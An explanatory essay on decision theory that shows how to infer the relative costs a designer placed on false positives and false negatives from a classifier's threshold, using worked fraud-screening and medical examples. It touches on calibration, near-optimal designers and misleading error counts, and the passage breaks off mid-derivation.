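# Inferring a designer's ethical trade-offs from a system's decision threshold

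## What a decision threshold is and how it relates to the costs of errors

A decision threshold is a cutoff that turns a number into an action. Banks, hospitals, courts and public agencies use software that scores each case, usually by estimating how likely some event is, and they handle cases above the cutoff differently from cases below it. A lender, for example, approves a loan when the estimated chance of repayment is high enough. In medicine, *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) cites an American guideline that recommends considering a preventive drug once a patient's estimated risk of invasive breast cancer over the next five years exceeds 0.0166.

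Unless the numbers separate the cases perfectly, any cutoff produces two kinds of mistakes, and moving it reduces one kind but increases the other. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, has a short formula for calculating the best cutoff from how bad each kind of mistake is. The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate from a cutoff how bad each kind of mistake would have to be for that cutoff to be best, but the designer may not hold those values.

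*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) describes inverse decision theory as working backward from a person's decisions under uncertainty to their loss function, which states how bad each combination of decision and true outcome is. The running example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack, and the basic version assumes that the doctor follows the rule with the lowest expected loss. Whether the inference carries over from a doctor to software that compares a number with 0.20 depends on the software, its numbers and what its designers were doing when they picked the cutoff.

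### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A decision threshold is the score at or above which a system acts, where the score is a number the system assigns to a case before deciding. For example, a benefits agency might use software to score each claim from 0 to 1. If the agency sends claims that score 0.20 or more to a fraud investigator and pays the rest without further checks, its threshold for investigating a claim is 0.20.

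A false positive is an action on a case that did not call for it, as when the agency investigates an honest claimant. A false negative is a failure to act on a case that did, such as paying a fraudulent claim. If the agency lowered the threshold to 0.10, it would catch more fraud but also investigate more honest people.

The score looks like a probability but may not be one. It is calibrated if about 20 per cent of the claims scored 0.20 turn out to be fraudulent, about 70 per cent of those scored 0.70, and so on for every other score. A score can rank cases correctly without being calibrated. Dividing every predicted cancer risk by ten would not change the ranking of patients, but, as Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) point out in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, a man at 40 per cent risk would be told 4 per cent and decline a biopsy he ought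 to have. The derivation that follows assumes calibration, so a claim's score equals its probability of being fraudulent, *p*. Lee and Wu (2016) make the same assumption about disease risks in *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* before they derive anything from a threshold.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose for the moment that correct decisions cost nothing. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of a false positive and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a false negative. If the agency investigates a claim, it errs only when the claimant is honest, which has probability $1-p$, so the expected cost of investigating is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. If it pays the claim, it errs only when the claim is fraudulent, so the expected cost of paying is $p\,C_{FN}$. Investigating is at least as good as paying when

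$$p\,C_{FN} \ge (1-p)\,C_{FP}.$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting the terms in *p* gives $p\,(C_{FP}+C_{FN}) \ge C_{FP}$. The agency should therefore investigate whenever *p* reaches

$$t = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

The best threshold is the false positive's share of the two costs added together. The same equation, solved for the costs, gives the cost ratio, which always means the cost of a false negative divided by the cost of a false positive:

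$$\frac{C_{FN}}{C_{FP}} = \frac{1-t}{t}.$$

For the fraud tool, the ratio is 0.80 / 0.20 = 4, so missing a fraud is four times as bad as investigating an honest claimant.

Suppose 100 claims all score exactly 0.20, so that 20 are fraudulent and 80 are honest, and that a false positive costs 1 unit and a false negative costs 4. Investigating all of them costs 80 × 1 = 80 units, and paying all of them costs 20 × 4 = 80 units, so the agency has no reason to prefer either. If the 100 claims score 0.25, investigating costs 75 units and paying costs 100, so the agency should investigate. If they score 0.10, investigating costs 90 units and paying costs 40, so it should pay.

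Each threshold between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one ratio of how bad it is to miss a case to how bad it is to act needlessly. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) make this point about medical treatment in *Decision curve analysis revisited*. A threshold of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1, which means the two errors are equally bad. A threshold of 0.1 gives a ratio of 9, and the breast cancer guideline's threshold of 0.0166, read the same way, gives about 59. Above 0.5, the ratio is less than 1, so needless action is the worse error.

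The ratio describes only borderline cases. Among claims that score exactly 0.20, five investigations uncover one fraud on average and the other four are needless, which gives the ratio of 4. In a medical example from the guide by Vickers and colleagues, a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10 per cent and a ratio of 9. Across all the claims it flags, the agency's success rate will be better than one in five because many of them score well above 0.20, so an agency that finds fraud in half of its investigations may still be using a threshold of 0.20.

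People use the formula both to derive a threshold from the relative harms of errors and to infer those harms from a threshold. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* starts from the judgement that missing a cancer does four times the harm of an unnecessary invasive procedure, and derives a threshold of 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) starts from a man who would accept a prostate biopsy at a 20 per cent risk of cancer but not below it, and infers that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as a needless biopsy. That inference is fairly safe because the man is assumed to have thought about his own biopsy and his own cancer, whereas for the fraud tool we have only the threshold.

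The threshold model comes from medicine. Pauker and Kassirer published it in 1975, in what Dominitz and Manski believe was its first derivation. Their 1980 paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, extended the model to two thresholds, one for ordering a test and one for treating without a test. According to *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), clinicians have made little use of the original model because its thresholds are implausibly different from those doctors apply in practice.

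### Costs relative to the correct decision

Correct decisions are rarely free. An investigation takes staff time even when it uncovers a fraud, and a full account therefore needs four costs, one for each combination of decision and truth. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), a paper on detecting an irregular heart rhythm, sets out the comparison in this form. With TP for a true positive (acting on a case that called for it) and TN for a true negative (leaving alone a case that did not), acting is at least as good when

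$$p\,C_{TP} + (1-p)\,C_{FP} \le p\,C_{FN} + (1-p)\,C_{TN},$$

and solving for *p* gives the threshold

$$t = \frac{C_{FP}-C_{TN}}{(C_{FP}-C_{TN}) + (C_{FN}-C_{TP})}.$$

The formula is the same as before, except that a difference replaces each cost. The first difference is how much worse it is to investigate an honest claimant than to pay them, and the second is how much worse it is to pay a fraudulent claim than to investigate it. Pauker and Kassirer described the same two differences as the net harm of treating a healthy patient and the net benefit of treating a sick one.

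Some invented figures show why the distinction matters. Say that an investigation takes £400 of staff time. An honest claimant also suffers distress and a delayed payment, which the agency prices at £600, so a false positive costs £1,000. Investigating a real fraud costs the same £400 plus £600 that the agency never recovers, again £1,000. A missed fraud costs £5,000, and paying an honest claim costs nothing. Dividing £5,000 by £1,000 gives a ratio of 5 and a threshold of about 0.17, which is wrong. Measured against the correct decision, the false negative costs £4,000 and the false positive £1,000, and the threshold is 0.20. (The £600 for distress is of course an ethical judgement in its own right, and it has disappeared into the total.)

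Both differences have to be positive. If investigators never recovered any money and deterred nobody, investigating a fraudster would only cost money, and the agency should investigate no one, whatever their score.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, warns that people often measure such costs from inconsistent baselines. The example is a table published with a set of German credit data, which assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, 5 to lending to one who defaults, and 0 to either correct decision. Elkan calls the table contradictory because a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the customer would have repaid. The objection is sound as bookkeeping, but the inconsistency doesn't change the threshold. In cash terms, a refusal costs 0, a good loan earns 1 and a bad loan loses 5. Wrongly refusing is therefore worse than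 lending by 1, and wrongly lending is worse than refusing by 5, as in the faulty table. In both versions, the bank should refuse once the chance of default reaches 1/6.

Only the ratio of the two differences enters the formula, so the four costs reduce to one number. Laidlaw and Russell prove as a lemma that any table of four costs ranks decision rules in the same order as a table with a single parameter between 0 and 1, and that parameter is the best threshold. A threshold therefore can't show how seriously its designer took either error. An official who regards both errors as grave injustices and one who regards both as minor nuisances will choose the same 0.20, provided they both think the same error is four times as bad as the other.

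### Minimising stated costs and applying a cutoff

An optimiser of stated costs is a system that uses costs supplied by its designers to choose the action with the lowest expected cost in each case. Elkan recommends building systems this way, by training a model to estimate probabilities and then calculating the best decision explicitly. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank screens card purchases. Refusing a legitimate purchase costs the bank 20 dollars because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth 20 dollars. Approving a fraudulent purchase loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2 per cent of it. With these figures, an optimiser would refuse a 50-dollar purchase once the chance of fraud reached about 23 per cent, and a 1,000-dollar purchase at less than 4 per cent, so its threshold depends on the purchase amount.

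The fraud tool only scores each claim and compares the score with 0.20. It uses the same cutoff for large and small claims, and nothing in the software records what an investigation costs or whom it hurts. Suppose the agency learned that investigations harm honest claimants so much that a false positive is twice as costly as it had believed. A system that optimised stated costs would change its decisions once someone entered the new figure, but the fraud tool has no place to enter it. Someone would have to work out that the ratio of the cost of a false negative to that of a false positive had fallen from 4 to 2, and replace 0.20 with 1/3.

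Some systems use a fixed cutoff that their designers are known to have derived from the costs of errors. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) covers software that decides whether a donated kidney stays in the standard order of offers. It sets the cost of wrongly keeping a kidney in that order at 1 and the cost of wrongly taking it out at β, derives the threshold 1/(1 + β), and lists seven values of β from 0.1 to 9. One set of results uses β = 0.5, which gives a threshold of two thirds. Like the fraud tool, such a system only compares two numbers when it runs, but anyone can look up the cost ratio its designers intended.

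A system's decisions alone may not show whether it is an optimiser. An optimiser given constant costs in the ratio of 4 to 1 will treat every claim exactly as the fraud tool does. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that do well on an objective represented inside it, so whether something is an optimiser depends on its internal workings and not on its behaviour. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle without running any search, because the optimiser was the person who designed it. The example comes from Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which credits it to Abram Demski. Hubinger and colleagues add that one can find an objective that fits the behaviour of anything, even a brick, but that for things which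 are not optimisers it may amount to no more than "do what this thing does".

One reply to Filan's post suggests that behaviour can still help identify an optimiser, because a real one would keep achieving its result in a much wider range of circumstances. The card purchases support this. A cutoff that changes as the sums grow suggests that the system is calculating with costs, but there is no sign of such a calculation if the cutoff stays at 0.20 for every claim.

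A threshold alone doesn't show whether its designer weighed false positives against false negatives. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) notes that people often leave the threshold at 0.5 by default, and that they may also choose it to fit a fixed budget or to reach a minimum value of some performance measure. Dominitz and Manski likewise observe that clinical guidelines commonly apply a conventional threshold to all patients. The formula gives a cost ratio for any threshold, even one chosen without comparing the costs of the two errors.

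### The implied ratio, the written objective and the designer's trade-off

A threshold's implied cost ratio is the ratio of error costs that would make that threshold optimal, whether or not anyone had that ratio in mind. If the fraud tool's score is calibrated, its implied cost ratio is 4, and anyone can calculate this without knowing about the agency.

The written objective is the loss function, weights or instructions the designer gave the system. The fraud tool's developers might have trained it to misclassify as few claims as possible, which weights false positives and false negatives at a ratio of 1. Elkan points out that standard learning methods built to maximise accuracy implicitly use a threshold of 0.5, so in that case the tool's threshold of 0.20 must have come from a later step.

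The designer's trade-off is how the designer actually weighed the two kinds of error when choosing the threshold. For example, the agency's managers might have agreed that a missed fraud was ten times as bad as a needless investigation. That weighting gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 0.09, but the agency had only enough investigators for claims scoring above 0.20, so the managers set the threshold there. The tool would then have an implied ratio of 4, a written objective of 1 and a designer's trade-off of 10, even though nobody had miscalculated. If instead a supplier delivered the software with the threshold already at 0.20 and nobody at the agency ever discussed it, the agency made no trade-off to infer.

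Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, draw a similar distinction for machine learning in general. Their "revealed specification" is what a system is observed to do, and the implied ratio is one way of summarising it. Their "design specification" is the objective built into the system, which corresponds to the written objective. Their "ideal specification" matches the designer's trade-off less closely, because it is a hypothetical description of everything the designer wants, whereas a trade-off is something a particular person did or did not make on a particular occasion. A manager who settled on 0.20 may care a great deal about honest claimants and still not have thought about them when choosing the number.

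## Working out the cost ratio that a threshold implies

The best reason to infer a trade-off from a threshold is that people often find it easier to decide cases than to say how bad each outcome would be. A benefits manager may not be able to say how many needless investigations are as bad as one missed fraud, but may have settled on a threshold of 0.20 after years of seeing what happens at other settings. That threshold is probably better evidence of the manager's priorities than a number given on the spot. Laidlaw and Russell similarly argue that observed decisions are often easier to obtain than expert feedback, and that people may judge badly when asked to compare outcomes in the abstract.

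### Losses that would justify an accepted practice

Inverse decision theory started from a difficulty in medicine. In *Inverse decision theory*, Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2006) observe that researchers can often estimate how common a disease is and how accurate its tests are, but have trouble specifying losses that cover both patients' health and money. Where doctors already share an accepted strategy, Swartz and colleagues propose finding all the losses under which that strategy would be best, which gives a region of possible losses rather than a single figure.

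Their example was the diagnosis and treatment of precancerous lesions of the cervix. An earlier conference abstract, *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio* (Swartz, Cox and colleagues, 2004), sets out the steps. Doctors began with a Pap smear, which samples cells from the cervix. If it was positive, they examined the cervix under magnification (a colposcopy). If that was positive, they took a biopsy, and if the biopsy was positive, they treated the patient. The researchers assumed that this sequence was optimal and took the accuracy of each test from the literature and a sample of 624 women. They then worked out a limit on the losses from each alternative that the doctors had passed over, because the accepted sequence had to be at least as good as that alternative.

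One alternative was to treat every woman with a positive colposcopy and skip the biopsy. The researchers found that this would be better if the net loss from treating a healthy woman was less than 1.4 times the cost of a biopsy. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that five in every seven women with a positive colposcopy are healthy, and that a biopsy costs 1 unit and is never wrong. Skipping the biopsy for seven women saves 7 units but means treating five healthy women, so it is better only if the net loss from each needless treatment is less than 7/5 = 1.4 units. If doctors who insist on the biopsy have chosen the best strategy, they must think a needless treatment is at least 1.4 times as bad as a biopsy.

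Together, the limits gave a lower bound of 0.0862 on the abstract's "cost-benefit ratio", which is the inverse of the cost ratio. A missed lesion was therefore at most about 11.6 times as bad as a needless treatment.

All of this assumes that the accepted practice was optimal. The 2006 paper reports evidence supporting the standard of care, but a year later, in *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis*, the same researchers (Davies, Cox and colleagues, 2007) concluded that it was probably not optimal, and that doctors would do better to take a biopsy from every patient with a positive Pap smear. They describe using the method to learn about the losses behind a practice that is optimal, or to find the losses that would have justified one that is not and ask whether those losses are reasonable.

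The implied cost ratio is also a check on any threshold. If the fraud tool investigated every claim that scored 0.001 or more, the ratio would be 999, which means treating one missed fraud as being as bad as 999 needless investigations. It is much more likely that nobody chose the threshold by comparing the two than that the agency believes this.

### Recovering the parameter from decisions

Laidlaw and Russell worked out how many decisions an observer would need to see in the simplest case, where a decider who always minimises expected loss chooses whether to act. Swartz and colleagues did not work this out.

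A single parameter, *c*, can replace all four costs. On this new scale a false positive costs *c* and a false negative costs 1 − *c*, so the cost ratio is (1 − *c*)/*c*. In the earlier example with the fraud tool, a false positive cost a net £1,000 and a false negative a net £4,000, which makes *c* 0.20. If a tenth of claims are fraudulent, the average cost per claim of any rule for choosing investigations is £5,000 times its average cost on the new scale, plus £100 because a real fraud costs the agency £1,000 even when it makes the right decision. The £5,000 and £100 are the same for every rule, so the rule with the lowest average cost in pounds also has the lowest average cost on the new scale.

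Since *c* is also an optimal decider's threshold, an observer who knows the probability for every case can locate *c* by finding where the decisions switch. If a doctor treats every patient whose chance of a heart attack is 22 per cent or more and sends home everyone at 18 per cent or less, *c* lies between 0.18 and 0.22.

How many decisions it takes depends on how many cases fall close to the threshold. Let ε be the largest error in *c* that the observer will accept, δ the acceptable chance of missing that target, and $p_c$ the density of cases around the threshold. Laidlaw and Russell prove that

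$$m \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

observed decisions are enough, where log is the natural logarithm. Suppose the observer wants *c* to within 0.02 with 95 per cent confidence, and cases are spread so that $p_c$ is 1. Then log(40) is about 3.69, and dividing it by 0.02 gives about 184 decisions.

With these figures, at least 2 per cent of cases fall in the band from *c* to *c* + 0.02, and at least 2 per cent in the band just below *c*. The observer needs one case from each band, because *c* lies between a case that leads to action and one that doesn't. The chance that 184 cases all miss the upper band is at most 0.98 to the power of 184, or about 2.4 per cent, and the same limit applies to the lower band. The chance of missing either band is therefore less than 5 per cent. If only one case in a thousand fell in each band, the observer would need about 3,700 decisions. Laidlaw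 and Russell show that no other method can improve on these numbers by more than a constant factor.

Working out the cost ratio from a very low threshold requires knowing the threshold much more exactly. If a threshold of 0.20 could be off by 0.02 in either direction, the cost ratio is between about 3.5 and 4.6. The same error in the breast cancer guideline's threshold of 0.0166 allows any ratio above about 26.

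When outcomes are certain, no number of decisions is enough to infer the cost ratio. Laidlaw and Russell compare two travellers who may have a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine the one with a perfectly accurate negative test, whatever they think about public health and personal freedom, so that decision gives no information about their priorities. People with different priorities may well disagree about the other, who has some symptoms and no test result. Similarly, if the fraud tool scored every claim either 0 or 1 and was always right, thresholds of 0.05 and 0.95 would lead to identical decisions, even though the first implies a ratio of 19 and the second about 0.05.

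Software often stores its threshold in a settings file, and an observer who can read the file doesn't need 184 decisions to infer it. The theorem is more useful when a supplier keeps the threshold secret. But the theorem assumes that the observer already knows the true probability for every case, which Laidlaw and Russell admit is rarely true in practice. Someone who reads 0.20 in the settings file also has to find out what share of claims scored 0.20 are fraudulent.

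### Why the designer has to be the optimiser

Unlike the person considered so far, the fraud tool does not use all the available information perfectly. Laidlaw and Russell's most useful result for such a system concerns deciders who choose from a restricted set of rules. In one version of their emergency-room example, the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, and so treats two patients with the same readings alike, even if an ECG would have told them apart. To someone who has seen the ECGs, the doctor's decisions may look suboptimal whatever the losses. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can still recover *c* exactly, provided the doctor picked the best of the rules that use only those two readings.

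The method replaces each patient's true probability with a new number. For each value of *c* from 0 to 1, the observer works out which of the restricted rules would be best. When *c* is low, needless treatment matters little, so the best rule treats the patient. The patient's number is the value of *c* at which the best rule stops treating them, and the doctor treats patients whose number is above the doctor's own *c*. This works only if raising *c* never adds patients to treatment. The formula for the number of decisions stays the same, except that $p_c$ is now the density of the new numbers around the threshold.

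A threshold on a score always meets that condition, because raising the threshold can only reduce the number of cases on which the system acts. As long as fraud becomes more common as the score rises, the number for each claim is the share of fraudulent claims among those with the same score.

Suppose the fraud tool ignores employment records, which would distinguish low-risk claims from high-risk claims with the same score. Half of the claims it scores 0.20 have a 5 per cent chance of being fraudulent, and the other half have a 35 per cent chance. Half of the claims it scores 0.19 have a 5 per cent chance, and the other half have a 33 per cent chance. With a threshold of 0.20, the tool investigates some claims with a 5 per cent chance of fraud and pays some with a 33 per cent chance. No cost ratio justifies both, because investigating at 5 per cent makes sense only if a missed fraud is at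 least 19 times as bad as a needless investigation, and paying at 33 per cent makes sense only if it is at most about twice as bad.

The tool can't separate the two kinds of claim that score 0.20, so the manager who set the threshold could only investigate all of them or none. On average, 20 per cent of these claims are fraudulent. If the manager chose the threshold with the lowest expected loss, the manager's cost ratio was 4, even if the score is crude.

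The designer therefore has to be the optimiser, but the system doesn't. Laidlaw and Russell write about people who apply their own rules, but their proof uses only the rule and how someone selected it, so it doesn't matter whether a doctor, a clerk or a line of code carries the rule out. Even a system that only compares two numbers can contain information about values, just as a speed limit can contain information about how a council weighs safety against journey times.

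The same reasoning applies to software that minimises stated costs. If a programmer entered a cost ratio of 4 as a placeholder and nobody changed it, the software would minimise those costs in every case, but its decisions would not be evidence of how anyone at the agency weighed the errors.

An observer also has to know which rules the designer could choose from. Laidlaw and Russell construct a case in which two pieces of information always point the same way. One decider acts when the first is positive and another acts when the second is, so their decisions are identical. But acting on the first piece is optimal when *c* is 2/5, and acting on the second is optimal when *c* is 3/5. The first decider therefore thinks a missed case is worse than a needless action, while the second thinks the opposite, and an observer can't tell from their decisions which is which. With software, anyone who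 has access to the code can see what goes into the score, but the code may not show whether the designer was free to pick any threshold. If the supplier offered only 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80, choosing 0.20 shows only that the designer preferred it to the other two.

### The calculation for an existing system

*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), a paper by a team at Facebook, makes the strongest practical case for working backwards from a system. The team recommends that designers decide openly how to weigh errors before they build anything, but acknowledges that many real systems got their decision rules through heuristics, inertia and perhaps mistakes. For these, the team works out the implied cost ratio, which it calls the system's "implied tradeoff", as

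$$\frac{C_{FN}}{C_{FP}} = \frac{1-r}{r},$$

where *r* is the share of cases at the threshold that turn out positive. If the score is calibrated, *r* equals the threshold itself.

In an example from Bakalar and colleagues, doctors group patients by their risk of cancer and decide which groups should have chemotherapy. The groups have risks of 10, about 17 (one in six), 25 and 50 per cent. The doctors treat women in the two riskiest groups, so the lowest risk they treat is 25 per cent, which gives a cost ratio of 3. They treat men in the three riskiest groups, so the lowest risk is one in six, which gives a ratio of 5. The team concludes that the policy treats a missed cancer as worse in men than in women. They see no problem if the hospital believes this. Otherwise something has gone wrong, and they suggest that the doctors may have overestimated men's risk.

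The figures of 3 and 5 are more exact than the example allows. Treating women at 25 per cent makes sense if the ratio is at least 3, and not treating those at one in six makes sense if it is at most 5, so any ratio from 3 to 5 fits. Bakalar and colleagues note that a range of thresholds can produce the same decisions. For men, the same reasoning gives a range from 5 to 9. A hospital that used a ratio of exactly 5 for everyone could have adopted both policies consistently, although it would have had to break a tie between treating and not treating differently for men and women.

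The calculation for a working system should use the groups on either side of the threshold. The formula gives one end of the range of possible cost ratios when applied to the share of positives in the lowest-scoring group the system acts on, and the other end when applied to the share in the highest-scoring group it leaves alone. If the fraud tool investigates claims at 0.20 and the next score down is 0.19, the ratio is between 4 and about 4.3, and the difference hardly matters. If no claim ever scores between 0.10 and 0.20, the decisions fit any ratio from 4 to 9. A designer who set the threshold at 0.20 may have had a ratio of 4 in mind, but a threshold of 0.12 would have produced the same decisions.

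The ratio can compare harms to the same person or to different people. In the cancer example, both errors harm the same patient. Bakalar and colleagues contrast this with a spam filter, where a false positive mostly harms the person whose post disappears and a false negative harms the people who have to see the spam. If a platform decides that a false positive is ten times as bad, the cost ratio is 0.1 and the threshold is about 0.91. That decision is about whose interests come first, and Bakalar and colleagues say it need not match any objective measure of harm. The fraud tool is more like the spam filter, because its false positives harm honest claimants and its false negatives cost public money.

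The paper is less careful at one point, where it says that the formula gives the cost ratio the decision maker "is operating under". A system that came about through inertia may have no such ratio. The team avoids this problem when it uses the number, because it compares ratios between groups to find inconsistencies, which are worth finding whether or not anyone intended them.

### Designers who are only nearly optimal

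The proofs for restricted rules hold only if the designer has found the best available threshold. Most designers would claim only to have found a good one. Laidlaw and Russell study this weaker assumption by considering a decider whose expected loss is within some margin of the lowest possible. They show that, however small the margin, there are decision problems in which no method can recover *c*, even from unlimited data. In their construction, nearly all the cases are certain and only a few are close calls, so a decider can move the threshold a long way with almost no increase in expected loss.

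The problem also arises in ordinary circumstances, because a claim close to the best threshold is one where investigating and paying cost nearly the same. Suppose that the fraud tool's scores are calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the designer's true parameter is *c* but the threshold is *t*, the tool makes the wrong decision on every claim between the two. On the scale where the two errors cost *c* and 1 − *c*, each of those decisions costs only the distance between the claim's score and *c*. This adds up to an average loss per claim of $(t-c)^2/2$, compared with a lowest possible loss of $c(1-c)/2$. As a share of the lowest possible loss, the extra loss is

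$$\frac{(t-c)^2}{c(1-c)}.$$

A designer who thought a missed fraud was nine times as bad as a needless investigation should have set the threshold at 0.10. Using 0.20 instead would raise the total loss by 0.01/0.09, or about 11 per cent. The agency's staff would probably not notice, since they would have to add up harms to which they have never assigned values.

If all we know is that the designer came within 10 per cent of the lowest possible loss, a threshold of 0.20 fits any cost ratio from about 1.9 to 8.7. If we know they came within 1 per cent, the range narrows to between about 3.1 and 5.1. To narrow it further, we would need evidence about the designer, such as a record of the other thresholds they tried and why they rejected them. More data about the tool's decisions would only confirm that the threshold is 0.20.

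A threshold of 0.20 chosen by a reasonably careful designer is therefore evidence that they considered a missed fraud the worse error, but not that they considered it four times as bad rather than three or six. Even the weaker claim assumes that they compared the errors when choosing the threshold and that they minimised expected loss, which people often don't do.

### Error counts and cost ratios

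Published evaluations usually report how many false positives and false negatives a system produced, but dividing one by the other does not give the cost ratio its designer accepted. If a tool raises 570 false alarms and misses 260 frauds, it does not follow that its designer accepted about 2.2 false alarms for each missed fraud. An invented set of 10,000 claims, with a calibrated score and a threshold of 0.20, shows why.

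| Score | Claims | Fraudulent | Honest | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8,000 | 160 | 7,840 | Pay |
| 0.10 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | Pay |
| 0.20 | 500 | 100 | 400 | Investigate |
| 0.50 | 300 | 150 | 150 | Investigate |
| 0.90 | 200 | 180 | 20 | Investigate |

The false positives are the 400 + 150 + 20 = 570 honest claimants under investigation, and the false negatives are the 160 + 100 = 260 frauds that the agency pays, a ratio of about 2.2. But if a missed fraud were only 2.2 times as bad as a needless investigation, the agency should not investigate the claims that score 0.20. Investigating them does 400 units of harm, while paying them would do 100 × 2.2 = 220. The threshold makes sense only if a missed fraud is at least 400 / 100 = 4 times as bad as a needless investigation.

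The counts are misleading because they include cases that don't affect where the threshold should be. Suppose the agency takes over another scheme and receives 20,000 more claims that score 0.02. It will miss another 400 frauds, and the ratio of false positives to false negatives will fall from 2.2 to about 0.9, as if the designer now considered a needless investigation worse than a missed fraud. If instead another office paid all the claims scoring 0.02 before they reached the tool, the ratio would rise to 5.7. In both cases, the threshold and the cost ratio it implies stay the same.

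The cost ratio describes only borderline cases. Bakalar and colleagues reach this conclusion because raising the threshold slightly changes the decision only for cases right at it, and they give the same reason for not judging moderation systems by their error rates. A group of users who often post "Happy birthday!" will have a low false positive rate because no system would remove those posts, and this has nothing to do with how the system treats the group's borderline posts.

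Counts become useful when they cover two thresholds, because subtracting one set from the other removes the cases that both thresholds treat alike. In the table, lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.20 adds 400 needless investigations and catches 100 more frauds, a ratio of 4. Lowering it again to 0.10 would add 900 needless investigations and catch another 100 frauds, a ratio of 9. If a designer minimising expected loss chose 0.20 over both 0.50 and 0.10, their cost ratio was between 4 and 9.

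If results are available for only one threshold, estimating the cost ratio requires an assumption about how the cases are distributed. Bakalar and colleagues need one for human moderators, who have no visible score. They use signal detection theory, a model from psychology, in which a moderator's impressions of harmless posts and of violating posts form two bell curves of equal width. The two error rates determine how far apart the curves are and where the moderator's threshold lies. The cost ratio can then be calculated using the share of posts that break the rules. If moderators wrongly flag 10 per cent of harmless posts and miss 20 per cent of violating ones, and a tenth of all posts are violating, the model gives a cost ratio of about 5.6, while dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of misses gives 4.5. They warn that the model will be wrong if posts come in three kinds (obviously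 harmless, obviously violating and truly ambiguous), which seems a fair description of a lot of moderation work.

Researchers now routinely read thresholds as ratios of harm. In *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, Washton and Toma (2026) test software that screens for misuse of prescription opioids. They convert thresholds into harm ratios with the usual formula, so a threshold of 0.25 implies a ratio of 3. The conversion is correct by definition in that passage, because they define the threshold as the probability at which a clinician would be indifferent between intervening and not intervening. But they chose their software's own threshold of 0.33 by trying 91 values and keeping the one with the highest F1 score, which combines the share of flagged people who have misused opioids with the share of misusers that the software flags.

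Washton and Toma's results let us compare the different calculations on real data. They trained the model with a cost ratio of 3. Putting the threshold of 0.33 into the formula gives a ratio of about 2. At that threshold, the software made 207 false positives and 110 false negatives among 1,937 people. Dividing those counts gives 1.9, but its closeness to 2 is a coincidence. At a threshold of 0.50, the model made 119 false positives and 139 false negatives. Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.33 thus added 88 false positives and found 29 more people who had misused opioids, or about three extra false positives for each extra person found. Washton and Toma calculate the same figure, 3.03, as the cost ratio above which the lower threshold has the lower total cost.

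If the score were calibrated, that figure would lie between 1 and 2, the cost ratios implied by thresholds of 0.50 and 0.33. But only 29 of the 117 people who scored between those thresholds (about 25 per cent) had misused opioids, so the score overstated the risk in that range.

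## Checking whether the score is a true probability

Published evaluations often don't reveal errors like the one in Washton and Toma's score. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery, studies of machine-learning models across medicine omit calibration more often than any other performance measure. Anyone who wants to infer a cost ratio from a threshold may therefore have to check the calibration themselves or use a method that doesn't depend on it.

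### How miscalibration changes the implied ratio

If a score isn't calibrated, the formula (1 − *t*)/*t* has to use the event rate at the threshold instead of *t*. The event rate is the share of cases scored close to the threshold that turn out positive.

Suppose the agency looks back at 100 claims that its fraud tool scored close to 0.20 and finds that only 5 were fraudulent. Investigating all 100 meant 95 needless investigations, while paying them all would have meant missing 5 frauds. Investigating them therefore makes sense only if a missed fraud is at least 95/5 = 19 times as bad as a needless investigation. If the scores were true probabilities, a threshold of 0.20 would imply a ratio of only 4 to 1. If 50 of the 100 claims had been fraudulent, the implied ratio would have been 1 to 1. The implied ratio is higher than the threshold suggests when scores near the threshold overstate the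 risk, and lower when they understate it.

Only the scores near the threshold matter here, so a general check on the system can miss the problem. Hoessly (2026) derives two such checks in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*. If the threshold reflects the real costs, using the system is better than acting on nobody when the event rate among all flagged cases is above the threshold, and better than acting on everybody when the event rate among all unflagged cases is below it. The invented set of 10,000 claims in the previous section would pass both checks even if only 25 of the 500 claims scored 0.20 were fraudulent, instead of 100. About 36 per cent of all flagged claims would still be fraudulent, and about 3 per cent of the rest. But only 5 per cent of the claims at the threshold would be fraudulent, and an agency with a cost ratio of 4 would do 475 units of harm by investigating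 those 500 claims, compared with 100 units by paying them.

### Estimating the event rate from published error rates

An observer who has the scores and outcomes can count the positives near the threshold. An observer who has only published figures can compare two thresholds, as in the previous section, and calculate the event rate among the cases between them. This requires the prevalence π (the share of all cases that are positive), along with the sensitivity (the share of positives that the system flags) and specificity (the share of negatives that it does not flag) at each threshold.

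Raising the threshold lowers the sensitivity by some amount ΔSe, so the cases between the two thresholds include a share π ΔSe of all cases that are positive. It also raises the specificity by ΔSp, so they include a share (1 − π) ΔSp that are negative. The event rate between the thresholds is therefore

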